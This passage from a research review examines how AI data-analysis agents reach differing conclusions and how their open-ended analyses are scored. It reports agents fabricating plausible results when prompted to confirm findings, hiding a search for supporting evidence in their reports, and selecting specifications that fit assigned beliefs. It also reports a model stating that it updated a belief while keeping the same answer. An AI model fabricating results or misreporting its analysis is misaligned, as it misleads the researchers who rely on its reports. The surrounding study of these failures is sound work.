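They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The score here measures how well the agent explained the hidden physics, using GPT-5.5.

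| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% |
| Free rewriting of the causal models | 70.7% |
| One causal model instead of six | 63.3% |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

Representing hypotheses as causal models and choosing experiments that distinguish between them made the largest difference. The rules for revising the models added only about four points. When hypotheses were written as text, the system did slightly worse than the basic agent, which scored 51.6%, so predicting and revising were not enough on their own.

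These gains also weaken the case that scaffolds hardly matter. Ríos-García and colleagues found little difference between two minimal scaffolds, whereas EvoSCM changes what the agent records, which experiments it runs and which revisions it may keep. But EvoSCM's setting was easier in some respects, because all the tests took place in simulators, where the agent could intervene freely and a true set of equations existed. An analyst with a fixed table of hospital records can't intervene, and several causal models may fit the records equally well.

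### Training models to revise

Park and colleagues also trained five of their models on cases in which a supporting fact is withdrawn. When the training and test cases came from the same task, accuracy where the answer should stay the same rose by an average of 32 to 53 percentage points, depending on the task, far more than with any instruction. Most of this gain did not carry over to other tasks. After training on the priority task alone, accuracy on the other three rose by only 2 to 6 points where the answer should stay the same, and accuracy on FOLIO fell by 3.6 points where the answer should change.

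A model might learn how one kind of puzzle works without learning to weigh the remaining evidence. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes training that targets the general skill more directly, using examples meant to teach a model to update probabilities as information arrives.

Neither approach addresses whether an agent will notice, without prompting, that a result in a long investigation bears on something it believes. Ríos-García and colleagues propose training agents to do this in their environments by scoring their reasoning as well as their answers. Such a score would also need to depend on the agent's later actions, because a model rewarded only for its written reasoning could learn to state that it had updated a belief and then submit the same answer, much as Claude did with the isopropyl ester.

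## Different conclusions from the same data

Two agents can test their hypotheses soundly, revise them when the evidence disagrees, and still reach opposite conclusions from the same table. Most research questions involve some choices that no statistical rule can settle. The clinic agent compared waits above and below 14 days, but it could have used 7 or 21 days. It could have counted late cancellations as missed appointments, counted them as kept, or excluded them. It could have included new patients or left them out, and adjusted for age or not. These four choices alone allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 analyses of one question.

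Each of the 36 is a specification, a complete set of choices about the outcome, sample, variables, model and method of inference. Researchers call the freedom to choose among specifications "researcher degrees of freedom". In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described the result as a "garden of forking paths" and argued that a p-value can be misleading even if the analyst runs only one test, because different data might have led the same analyst to a different test.

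### Teams of human analysts

In a 2018 experiment, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same soccer data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Bertran and colleagues recount that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so one team found slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players and another found nearly triple the odds.

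*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Of the participants, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. The organisers recorded the teams' choices in detail, but those choices explained very little of the variation in results.

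Some of the disagreement may come from the vagueness of the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because the data included different measures of immigration and six areas of policy, from jobs to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science rather than find the best test. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Vague questions are common, but a wide range of answers is less alarming when the question is vague than when it is precise.

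The problem also occurs outside the social sciences. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes how 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the images the same way.

### Agents without a preferred answer

One such experiment, in finance, involved 343 researchers and about 27 years of work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated its design with 150 Claude Code agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. Of these agents, 100 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each analysed ten years of trades in a large US stock fund and independently estimated six yearly trends, such as the change in trading volume.

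The agents disagreed, often because of a single choice about measurement. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the volume estimates. Both answers can be correct, because dollar volume also depends on the share price. The results on market efficiency were harder to reconcile. Some agents measured efficiency by how well one price change predicts the next. Using the absolute value of that correlation, instead of keeping its sign, changed the median trend from −0.6% to +1.6% a year.

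Agents running on different models tended to use different measures. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used correlations between price changes, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them counted shares when measuring volume. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points among the Claude agents but only 1.7 among the Codex agents. The Codex agents' agreement came almost entirely from using the same measure, so someone who ran only Codex might mistake it for a sign of a robust result.

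None of the 150 Claude agents calculated relative changes, although 58% of teams in the human study did. The agents all fitted a trend line instead. Their instructions were to find an average change per year, which may have encouraged the use of trend lines.

Peer review among the agents barely changed the range of their estimates. After reading written reviews by other agents, 42% of the agents changed their measure. Across the six questions, 28% of agents moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

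The agents then read the five top-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the range of estimates shrank by 80–99%, but apparently because the agents imitated what they read. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If agents agree after reading one another's work, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best analysis.

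Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined the worry that agents will make research more uniform. They gave the immigration question from Breznau's experiment to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each 20 times. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex fitted 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. No agent's model matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices. The agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human teams', and in all three groups most confidence intervals included zero. However, the agents considered a narrower range of countries than the human teams. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that agents all analyse data in the same way, but they can overlook the same things.

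### Telling an agent which answer to find

Bertran and colleagues measured how far a prompt can shift conclusions. Besides the soccer data, they used a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running US election survey, which they used to study television news. They specified in advance which quantity the agents should estimate, so differences in the meaning of the question should matter less than in Breznau's experiment. Four models analysed each dataset with five prompts:

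- a neutral prompt
- a sceptical one, which told the agent that it suspected the hypothesis was false
- an enthusiastic one, which told the agent that it was already convinced the hypothesis was true
- one that told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support
- a more forceful version of the search prompt, which also told the agent to hide this aim in its report

Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most forceful prompt than with the sceptical one. Belief alone mattered much less, as the difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts was modest and their p-values were largely indistinguishable from those with the neutral prompt.

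The study's AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs, including 53% and 57% of those with the two search prompts and 21–23% of those with the other prompts. This narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it, so a user could still have obtained a favourable report that passed the audit.

The search prompts described the task to these agents as a stress test of how strongly the data could be made to support the hypothesis, and instructed them to use one-sided tests and avoid held-out data. The results therefore show how easily a user can obtain a preferred conclusion, not that agents look for one unprompted. However, agents can also produce false positives when a prompt merely asks for a compelling finding.

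A report may also leave out choices that affected its conclusion. Balaji and colleagues examined the code from 204 of the soccer runs, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 19 of the human teams. About 7–9% of the choices in the code did not appear in the written reports. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' choices into 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 choices they extracted fit none of them. In Balaji's analysis, the choice most strongly associated with an agent's verdict was how it calculated standard errors, which many readers would skip.

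Alizadeh and colleagues looked separately at the numbers an agent computes and the conclusion it draws from them. In some runs, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social programmes. In others, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Runs that supported the hypothesis | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
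|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The instruction to select supporting results nearly reversed Claude's conclusions but had little effect on the overall distribution of its estimates. The average share of estimates in a run that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%.

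Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. In 11 of 20 neutral runs, Claude wrote into its plan what would count as support, such as significant negative effects for at least four of the six policies. It did so in only 8 of 20 runs when the prompt asked for supporting results, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a verdict of support. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 of the 20 runs ended in a verdict of support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 in the neutral condition. Writing down a rule may help only if someone else chooses it or checks that the agent followed it.

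Pressure to confirm a result can also lead to fabrication. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce published results. Both correctly concluded that one analysis could not be completed, but when the prompt encouraged them to confirm the findings, they invented plausible results, using numbers from the published paper to fill the gaps. Such prompts did not lower their overall accuracy, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

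### When a stated belief is enough

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that belief had a much larger effect. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing belief. The researchers asked every agent for a rigorous analysis and none for a particular result.

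Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then selected one of the 100 specifications as its main finding. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results.

The researchers compared the immigration results with those of 42 human teams from Breznau's experiment. Each estimate is the change in support for welfare, in percentage points, for each percentage-point increase in immigrants' share of the population. Human teams that favoured immigration reported estimates 2.8 points higher, on average, than teams that opposed it. The corresponding gap between agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

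The human gap is disputed. Borjas and Breznau (2026) found it in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* by reanalysing the experiment using the views on immigration policy that participants had stated beforehand. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) report in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that a coding error effectively excluded 80 results from four teams whose findings contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the association was no longer statistically significant. The 72% figure therefore can't establish that agents are nearly as biased as people. The evidence that the agents' beliefs affected their results is stronger, because the researchers assigned the beliefs and held everything else constant.

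The gap between agents was close to zero in the first round. It grew over the next nine rounds, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try. It widened again when they chose their main findings, which fitted their assigned beliefs better than the average specification from the last round.

Two traces show how this can happen. In both, the agent found small negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated them as evidence of an effect. The agent with the pro-immigration belief suspected that differences between countries were responsible and planned to adjust for them. This adjustment is a standard and sensible check, but only the agent whose belief the result contradicted planned to make it.

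The choice of immigration measure had a similar effect. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already in a country usually gave negative results, while those that used recent arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief were more likely to use recent arrivals. This supports Engzell's point that the question combines several hypotheses, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues told every agent to use the same measures of immigration and welfare support.

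A gap of 0.8 points also remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any relationship left in the data was due to chance. So two groups of agents could reach opposing conclusions from noise. Codex agents with GPT-5.4 showed similar gaps on both the real and the shuffled data.

Most of these analyses passed review. A separate AI reviewer, also GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), and the results above include only those. People with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs.

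A pass meant only that a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. The human reviewers often disagreed, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on 28 of the 40. More importantly, all the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification but not the 99 that the agent had passed over. A careful reviewer could approve each report separately without learning that the agents had selected results in opposite directions.

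### Why the studies disagree about belief

Alizadeh and colleagues used the same survey as Miao and colleagues, but the stated belief barely changed their agents' average estimates. The small rise in supporting verdicts was within the range expected by chance. The studies differed in several ways that might explain the contrasting results.

| | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
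|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Agent decides how many | Agent decides how many | 100, over ten rounds |
| Belief appears in the prompt | Once | Once | At the start, with a reminder every round |
| Main comparison | Verdicts and p-values | Average of all estimates, and verdicts | The one estimate the agent selected |
| Effect of belief | Modest | No clear effect | Large |

The length of the search is a plausible reason why beliefs mattered more in Miao's study than in the other two. In round one, the same beliefs made almost no difference, which is consistent with the other studies. Each later round gave the agent another chance to question results that contradicted its beliefs and pursue those that supported them. But length can't be the only reason, because Claude Code also fitted dozens of models per run in Alizadeh's study. Those agents wrote a plan before the analysis, which may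 have limited how much early results influenced later choices, whereas Miao's agents had to explain after each round what they would change.

Miao's prompts also emphasized belief more than Bertran's did. The initial prompt told the agent to approach the analysis from its perspective and trust its judgment about which findings were most credible. Every round began with "Recall your perspective on this research question." Bertran's enthusiastic prompt appeared only once and told the agent to stick to sound practice. An agent might reasonably have taken Miao's repeated reminders as a hint about what the user wanted.

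The choice of outcome also matters. Alizadeh's study averaged all of a run's estimates, which can't show whether the agent selected a favourable one at the end. But Miao and colleagues found that the averages also diverged during the search, so the choice of outcome doesn't explain the whole difference. The studies also used different models, and nobody has yet varied the reminders, the number of rounds and the planning separately. The evidence so far suggests that mentioning a belief once has little effect on a short analysis, but repeating it through a long search can have a large one.

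### The m-value

If the final report can't reveal how unusual an analysis is, one remedy is to compare it with many other acceptable analyses of the same data. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"):

m(*t*₀) = 2 × min{P[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], P[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀]}

Here *t*₀ is the reported result, *A* is a specification drawn at random from a reference set of acceptable specifications, and *T*(*A*) is the result *A* gives on the same data. The formula takes the share of specifications with results at least as low as the reported one and the share with results at least as high, then doubles the smaller share.

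Suppose a report gives a z-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) of −4, and 120 of 4,000 reference specifications give −4 or lower. That share, 0.03, is the smaller of the two tails, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.06. A p-value is based on how the result would vary if the same analysis were run on new data, whereas an m-value is based on how it would vary across analyses of the same data. A result for which both are low may be statistically significant only because of an unusual specification.

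Agentic Bootstrap is the researchers' method for building the reference set:

1. A language model writes prompts for analysts with opposing beliefs and for a neutral one.
2. Several agents run with each prompt and record every specification they try, including those they would normally discard.
3. A reviewing agent removes specifications with major errors.
4. The program compares the reported result with the remaining ones.

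For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained. Each run cost about $1.68, so the whole set cost about $100. Researchers can reuse the set for any report on the same question and data.

The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses could find a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The corresponding range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who relied on one interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

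Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by the 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05 and 1.8% had m-values below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random draws from the reference set. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had m-values below 0.05.

The researchers see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but people may also analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never used. Miao and colleagues also screened the agents' specifications for major errors but kept every human one with a usable z-statistic. Some extreme human results could therefore come from standard errors that were too small, rather than a search for striking findings.

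### Which analyses belong in the reference set

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value depends on which agents and prompts produced the reference set. In the trading data, for example, a finding that volume rose by 6% a year would look ordinary among the Claude agents, many of which measured volume in dollars, but extreme among the Codex agents, nearly all of which counted shares.

To check this, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the immigration reference set with Codex. The new m-values ranked the human results in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), and 93% of the results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. Much of that 93% agreement could be due to chance, since two sets that each flagged 13.5% of the results at random would agree on about 77% of them. The check changed the model and its scaffold but not the instructions, which named seven kinds of choice for the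 agents to vary. A different list could have produced a different reference set. Anyone who reports an m-value therefore needs to publish the models, prompts and review rules used to produce it.

Even with a good reference set, an m-value measures how typical a result is, not whether it is true. In the clinic example, most analysts might compare Mondays with other days without considering how long patients had waited. A report that Mondays matter would then have a high m-value, while the better analysis, which found almost no difference between days for patients with similar waits, would look extreme.

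The m-value also doesn't correct a p-value for an agent's search. The method from Gunsilius and colleagues makes this correction by rerunning the same agent on subsamples of the data. The two methods can give conflicting results. Given data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification, so its p-value would need little correction. But if that specification were unusual, its m-value could still be low.

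Gao and Xiao address the problem of the reference set by listing the choices directly instead of sampling them from many runs. One agent lists the possible choices for a published study, and another rates each as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen the results. A program then runs a set of combinations drawn mainly from the valid choices. Across ten management studies, the share of combinations that kept both the direction and the significance of the published result ranged from 0% to 78%. The procedure cost $28 to $96 per study. It makes the rules for inclusion explicit, but still leaves out any approach that the first agent doesn't list.

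## Scoring an analysis that has no answer key

When several analyses of the same data are acceptable, an agent can differ from an answer key without being wrong. Suppose a test uses the clinic's data, and its reference answer is "patients miss more appointments when the wait exceeds 14 days". An agent that used a cut-off of 21 days would have found nearly the same pattern. Another might find that patients who miss one appointment tend to miss the next, which could be true and useful but isn't in the key. A third could write down the reference answer without looking at the data. A good scoring method would reward the first two agents and not the third. The main methods each handle some of these cases badly.

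### Matching a published hypothesis

The 264 real tasks in *DiscoveryBench* come from more than 20 published papers in six fields, including sociology, biology and economics. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and their collaborators reproduced each analysis before including it. For papers that used public datasets, this took up to 90 hours of work per dataset, and about 30% of the attempts failed. Another 903 tasks use synthetic data, for which a language model invented the variables and the formulas that link them.

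The team turned each hypothesis into a question by hiding its context, its variables or its relationship. For example, one reference hypothesis is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on college completion for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). The agent gets the data and has to work out how the two effects compare.

An LLM judge, originally a version of GPT-4, splits the reference and the agent's answer into sub-hypotheses and pairs up those with the same context. The score is then:

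score = context F1 × average over matched pairs of (variable F1 × relationship accuracy)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's items that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's items that the agent gave). Relationship accuracy is 100 if the agent gives the same relationship as the reference, 50 if it gives a vaguer one that includes it, and 0 otherwise.

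Suppose an agent answers that socioeconomic status and test scores both affect college completion, and that the effects differ between women and men. If the judge treats this as one claim about the whole sample, the context F1 is 1. The agent named four variables, including all three in the reference, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the variable F1 is 0.86. The relationship earns 50 because the agent didn't specify which group has the larger effect. The score is 1 × 0.86 × 50, or 43. If the agent also made a claim about some group that the reference doesn't mention, the context F1 would fall to 0.67 and the score to 29. The extra variable and the extra claim lower the score even if both are correct.

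*PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which adapts these tasks for agents that work with simulated researchers, points out that the score measures only agreement with the reference, not whether the agent ran the analysis correctly. An agent may not even need the data. In 2024, Llama 3 scored 11.5 when it guessed from the question and a description of the dataset, and between 11.5 and 13.5 when it could analyse the data, unless it also got feedback on its score.

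### DiscoveryBench scores since 2024

The best score at release, widely quoted as 25%, came from a GPT-4o agent that had up to three attempts and was told its score after each one. Nobody exploring new data could get such feedback. Without it, the best score was 16.3%.

*ASTABENCH* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, October 2025) made DiscoveryBench the data analysis part of a suite of 11 benchmarks for research agents. *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026) then reported a higher score for a system that collects evidence from both a ReAct agent and a direct reading of the tables.

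| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 preview | 16.3 | No feedback |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 24.5 | Told its score after each attempt |
| October 2025 | Best agent in AstaBench, a plain ReAct loop | 33.7 | 239 test tasks |
| 2026 | Agentics 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3 | 186 tasks |

Among systems without feedback, the best score roughly doubled between 2024 and October 2025, a much larger improvement than the headline figures of 25% and 34% suggest. But the judge also changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which may account for some of the rise. The last two rows aren't fully comparable either, because Gliozzo and colleagues left out some tasks.

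Their agents identified contexts and variables fairly well but often got the relationship wrong. One version read the tables as text and never ran code to fit a statistical model. It was still competitive on five of the ten groups of tasks, some of which use very small tables. One group has six files with two rows each.

Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 2026) added results for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 came first in data analysis, but the top score in that category had risen only moderately, while top scores for coding and complete research projects had risen substantially. The announcement gives no percentage for data analysis, and the runs predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

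Slow progress could mean that agents are still poor at this kind of analysis, or that they often give defensible answers that don't match the reference. DiscoveryBench aims for questions with only one answer, but analysts can reach different answers even to a precise question. Scores for human experts on the same tasks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Matching experts' decisions

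Another approach is to collect many acceptable analyses and give credit for any of them. For *BLADE*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 analysts, who worked independently on 12 datasets, each with a research question. One was the question about soccer referees and red cards. GPT-4 then suggested further options, and the analysts rated each other's decisions and GPT-4's as justifiable or not. The resulting key contains 536 decisions.

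An agent can earn credit for three kinds of decision:

- **Variables:** for example, adjusting for how physically imposing a player is. GPT-4o checks whether the agent's variable means the same as an expert's.
- **Data preparation:** for example, computing body mass index from height and weight. A program compares the resulting columns, so differently written code gets full credit if it produces the same values. An agent also gets partial credit for correct early steps.
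- **Statistical model:** GPT-4o describes the agent's model in words and compares the description with the experts' models.

The overall score combines precision with coverage, which is the share of the experts' decisions that appear in at least one of ten runs.

The published results are now mainly of historical interest. The best agent ran on GPT-4o and scored 44.8 out of 100. When language models wrote an analysis in one go, they covered less than 13% of the experts' statistical models and less than 27% of the experts' data preparation decisions. They covered more when they could explore the data first. Gu and colleagues concluded that the language models mostly produced basic analyses. That may no longer hold, since Claude Code fitted more statistical models per run than human teams did in a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues.

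BLADE solves part of the original problem because two agents can make different choices and both get credit. But an agent that used the same excellent analysis in all ten runs would have low coverage. The key also contains only decisions that the analysts or GPT-4 thought of. Gu and colleagues don't score the interpretation of results, so an agent could fit an approved model and draw the wrong conclusion from it without losing points.

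### Matching a list of insights

InsightBench, which Sahu and colleagues presented in 2025, is closer to open-ended exploration. It has 100 business datasets, each with a broad goal, and 475 reference insights. A judge compares each reference insight with everything the agent reported and keeps the score of the best match. The agent's final score is the average of these, so also reporting false findings doesn't lower it.

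In *InsightEval*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 50 cases and found five kinds of fault: vague goals, undefined question types, questions about columns that don't exist, unreasonable insights and duplicates. One question is about differences between departments, but the table has no department column. One reference insight is that there is too little data on cost reduction, although the table has a category for it. Another dataset lists the same finding about printer faults twice.

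Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 20 reference insights that *DataSTORM*, their system for researching databases and the web, had matched poorly, with a score of at most 0.5. They attributed 9 of the 20 poor matches (45%) to annotation errors in the references. One of these references labels Tokyo and London as cities with high retention, without evidence. The error rate for the whole benchmark should be lower, because a good agent has no reason to report an unsupported claim, and so faulty references should be more common among poor matches. With only 20 insights sampled, the true rate even among poor matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

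The original judge, Llama 3, was also faulty. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly always gave 7 out of 10, even when the insights clearly didn't match, because it copied the score from an example in its prompt. Later researchers replaced it. In *DataSage*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used G-Eval, a method for prompting a language model to score text. Both teams compared their own system with AgentPoirot, the agent released with InsightBench.

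| Comparison | Model behind the agents | Judge | AgentPoirot | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSage | GPT-4o | G-Eval | 32.8% | 35.3% |
| DataSTORM | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 47.1% | 61.9% |
| DataSTORM | GPT-5 | Qwen3-30B | 49.9% | 69.3% |

The last two rows cover the same systems and differ only in the judge. DataSTORM led under both judges, by 14.8 points with one and 19.4 with the other. The lower scores in the first row may come from the judge, the weaker model or both. An InsightBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

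Zhu and colleagues' replacement, InsightEval, has clearer goals and ten checked insights for each of 100 datasets. It also scores precision by finding the best match in the reference list for each insight the agent reported. Precision and recall are then combined into an F1 score. On a sample of 30 cases, F1 was closer than recall to the scores given by ten human experts. This is weak evidence that F1 is the better measure, because the experts' scores were higher than recall, and any measure that raised all the scores would have moved them closer. F1 raised them because precision was higher than recall for every agent.

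Precision also penalises true findings that aren't on the list, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge is representative rather than complete. To correct for this, they send unmatched insights to three language models and count an insight as novel if at least two judge it correct. The models are given the goal, a description of the table and earlier insights. They don't rerun the analysis, so they can reject an implausible finding but can't reliably detect a plausible one that is false.

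### Checklists, rankings, reviewers and traces

Checklists like the one in DDR-Bench also give no credit for findings that nobody listed, and they can favour one expert's view of a topic. For DataSTORM, a language model derived criteria from 20 expert articles on armed conflict and used them to grade reports on the same topics. DataSTORM's reports met 61.8% of the criteria and those from OpenAI's Deep Research met 51.2%, but a report with a different and equally good thesis would have scored lower.

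Ranking reports head-to-head, as in HypoArena, requires no list and makes it easier to compare reports that cover different things. But one report will rank first even if all of them are wrong.

Expert reviewers can notice things that a predefined list misses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues recruited ten people with an average of 13 years' experience in journalism to compare reports without knowing which system had written them. The reviewers preferred DataSTORM's thesis and angle to Deep Research's in 57.5% of comparisons. They preferred DataSTORM to the expert article in 47.5% of comparisons, and Deep Research to the expert article in 30%. A GPT-5 judge ranked the two systems in the same order but rated DataSTORM slightly higher than the reviewers did, at 52.6 on a scale where 50 means as good as the expert article. GPT-5 also did DataSTORM's exploration, so its ratings may have favoured a style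 like its own.

The journalists made only 40 evaluations, and of seven ratings of newsworthiness, only originality differed significantly between the two systems. They rated the reports' value as journalism, not whether the numbers matched the database. In Miao's study of assigned beliefs, reviewers did not see the analyses that each agent had passed over, so they could not check them.

An auditor can read an agent's traces to check whether the agent tried other analyses or ignored a contrary result. But reading traces is slow, and a clean trace doesn't prove that the conclusion is true, because the agent may have carefully followed a flawed plan.

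*TruthInsightBench* (2026) describes a way to score an agent's evidence without deciding in advance what the agent should find. The agent gets data and a neutral objective, and a program then uses the files the agent produced to score the evidence for its claims on 29 items. A null result or counterexample can score as high as a positive finding. The systems tested were competent at coding and documentation but lost points on controls, robustness checks, tests that could refute their claims, and validation on other datasets. Their totals all fell between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no reliable difference between any two. The systems may have been equally good, or the scale may be too coarse to distinguish them.

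### How far judges and experts agree

Most of these methods rely on an LLM judge at some point. Researchers usually compare a judge with human raters using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), annotators checked 450 answers to data analysis questions against the correct answers and marked each one right or wrong. They agreed with the LLM judge on 93.1% of them. Chance agreement was about 50%, so κ = (0.931 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.86. In 22 of the 31 disagreements, the judge was too lenient, accepting an answer that the annotators had rejected.

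Three other studies cover harder judgments. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares LLM judges with five experts. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) tests a judge on open answers. *PRBench* (2025) tests how well several judges decide whether a response meets criteria written by experts.

| What the judge assesses | κ, judge and experts | κ, between experts |
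|---|---|---|
| Data analysis answers, with the correct answer supplied | 0.86 | – |
| Validity of proposed scientific laws | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure of proposed laws, on five levels | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
| Medical exam answers, with a reference supplied | 0.65 | – |
| Professional reasoning, against set criteria | 0.54–0.61 | 0.59 |

The third row uses a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. The judge gave exactly the same score as the experts in only 66.7% of cases.

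Agreement was highest when the judge only had to compare an answer with a known one. On the medical exams, the reference answer wasn't always the only correct one, so the judge also needed medical knowledge. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a judge's high agreement on questions with an answer key doesn't carry over to open-ended reports.

In the last row, the better judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, so they are reasonable substitutes for a single expert, but experts often disagree on this task. Scoring many cases tends to average out a judge's random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent preference for longer reports or for the judge's own model family. In AstaBench, for example, a Claude model judges complete research projects, the category in which Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and Ai2 flags this as a caveat. When Ai2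 had to replace an older judge for that category, the new one was notably stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code, so Ai2 rescored the earlier agents.

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. In *RECOM* (2026), three open models rated answers to Reddit questions. Their agreement was 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ that works for more than two raters. They could still share the same mistakes. For example, several copies of the Llama 3 judge that gave nearly everything 7 out of 10 would have agreed almost perfectly.

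Expert agreement depends heavily on what the experts are rating. The BLADE analysts' agreement was 75% on each other's data preparation and 80% on each other's choice of variables, but only 27% and 13% on GPT-4's suggestions. Some of those suggestions were probably poor in ways that only some analysts noticed, and others may have been borderline. Open-ended agents will often produce such cases. Reviewers in Miao's study also often disagreed about whether an agent's analysis was defensible. A benchmark that reports only the majority verdict hides this uncertainty.

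### Questions with an objective answer

Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by building a known answer into the data, as in HypoBench and OpenHypBench. The evaluator in *Searching for What Matters*, for example, measures each claimed effect on 60,000 newly simulated rows, so scoring doesn't depend on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

DiscoveryBench allows a rough comparison between synthetic and real data. With the same simple method, GPT-4o scored 14.1 on the synthetic tasks and 15.5 on the real ones. DiscoveryBench interprets such similarities as a sign that the synthetic tasks capture the complexity of real work, but two tests can be equally hard for different reasons. A simulator contains only the mechanisms and flaws that someone built into it, and it may let an agent experiment freely. A real clinic might start recording cancellations differently halfway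 through the year, or lose the records of patients who moved away, without documenting either.

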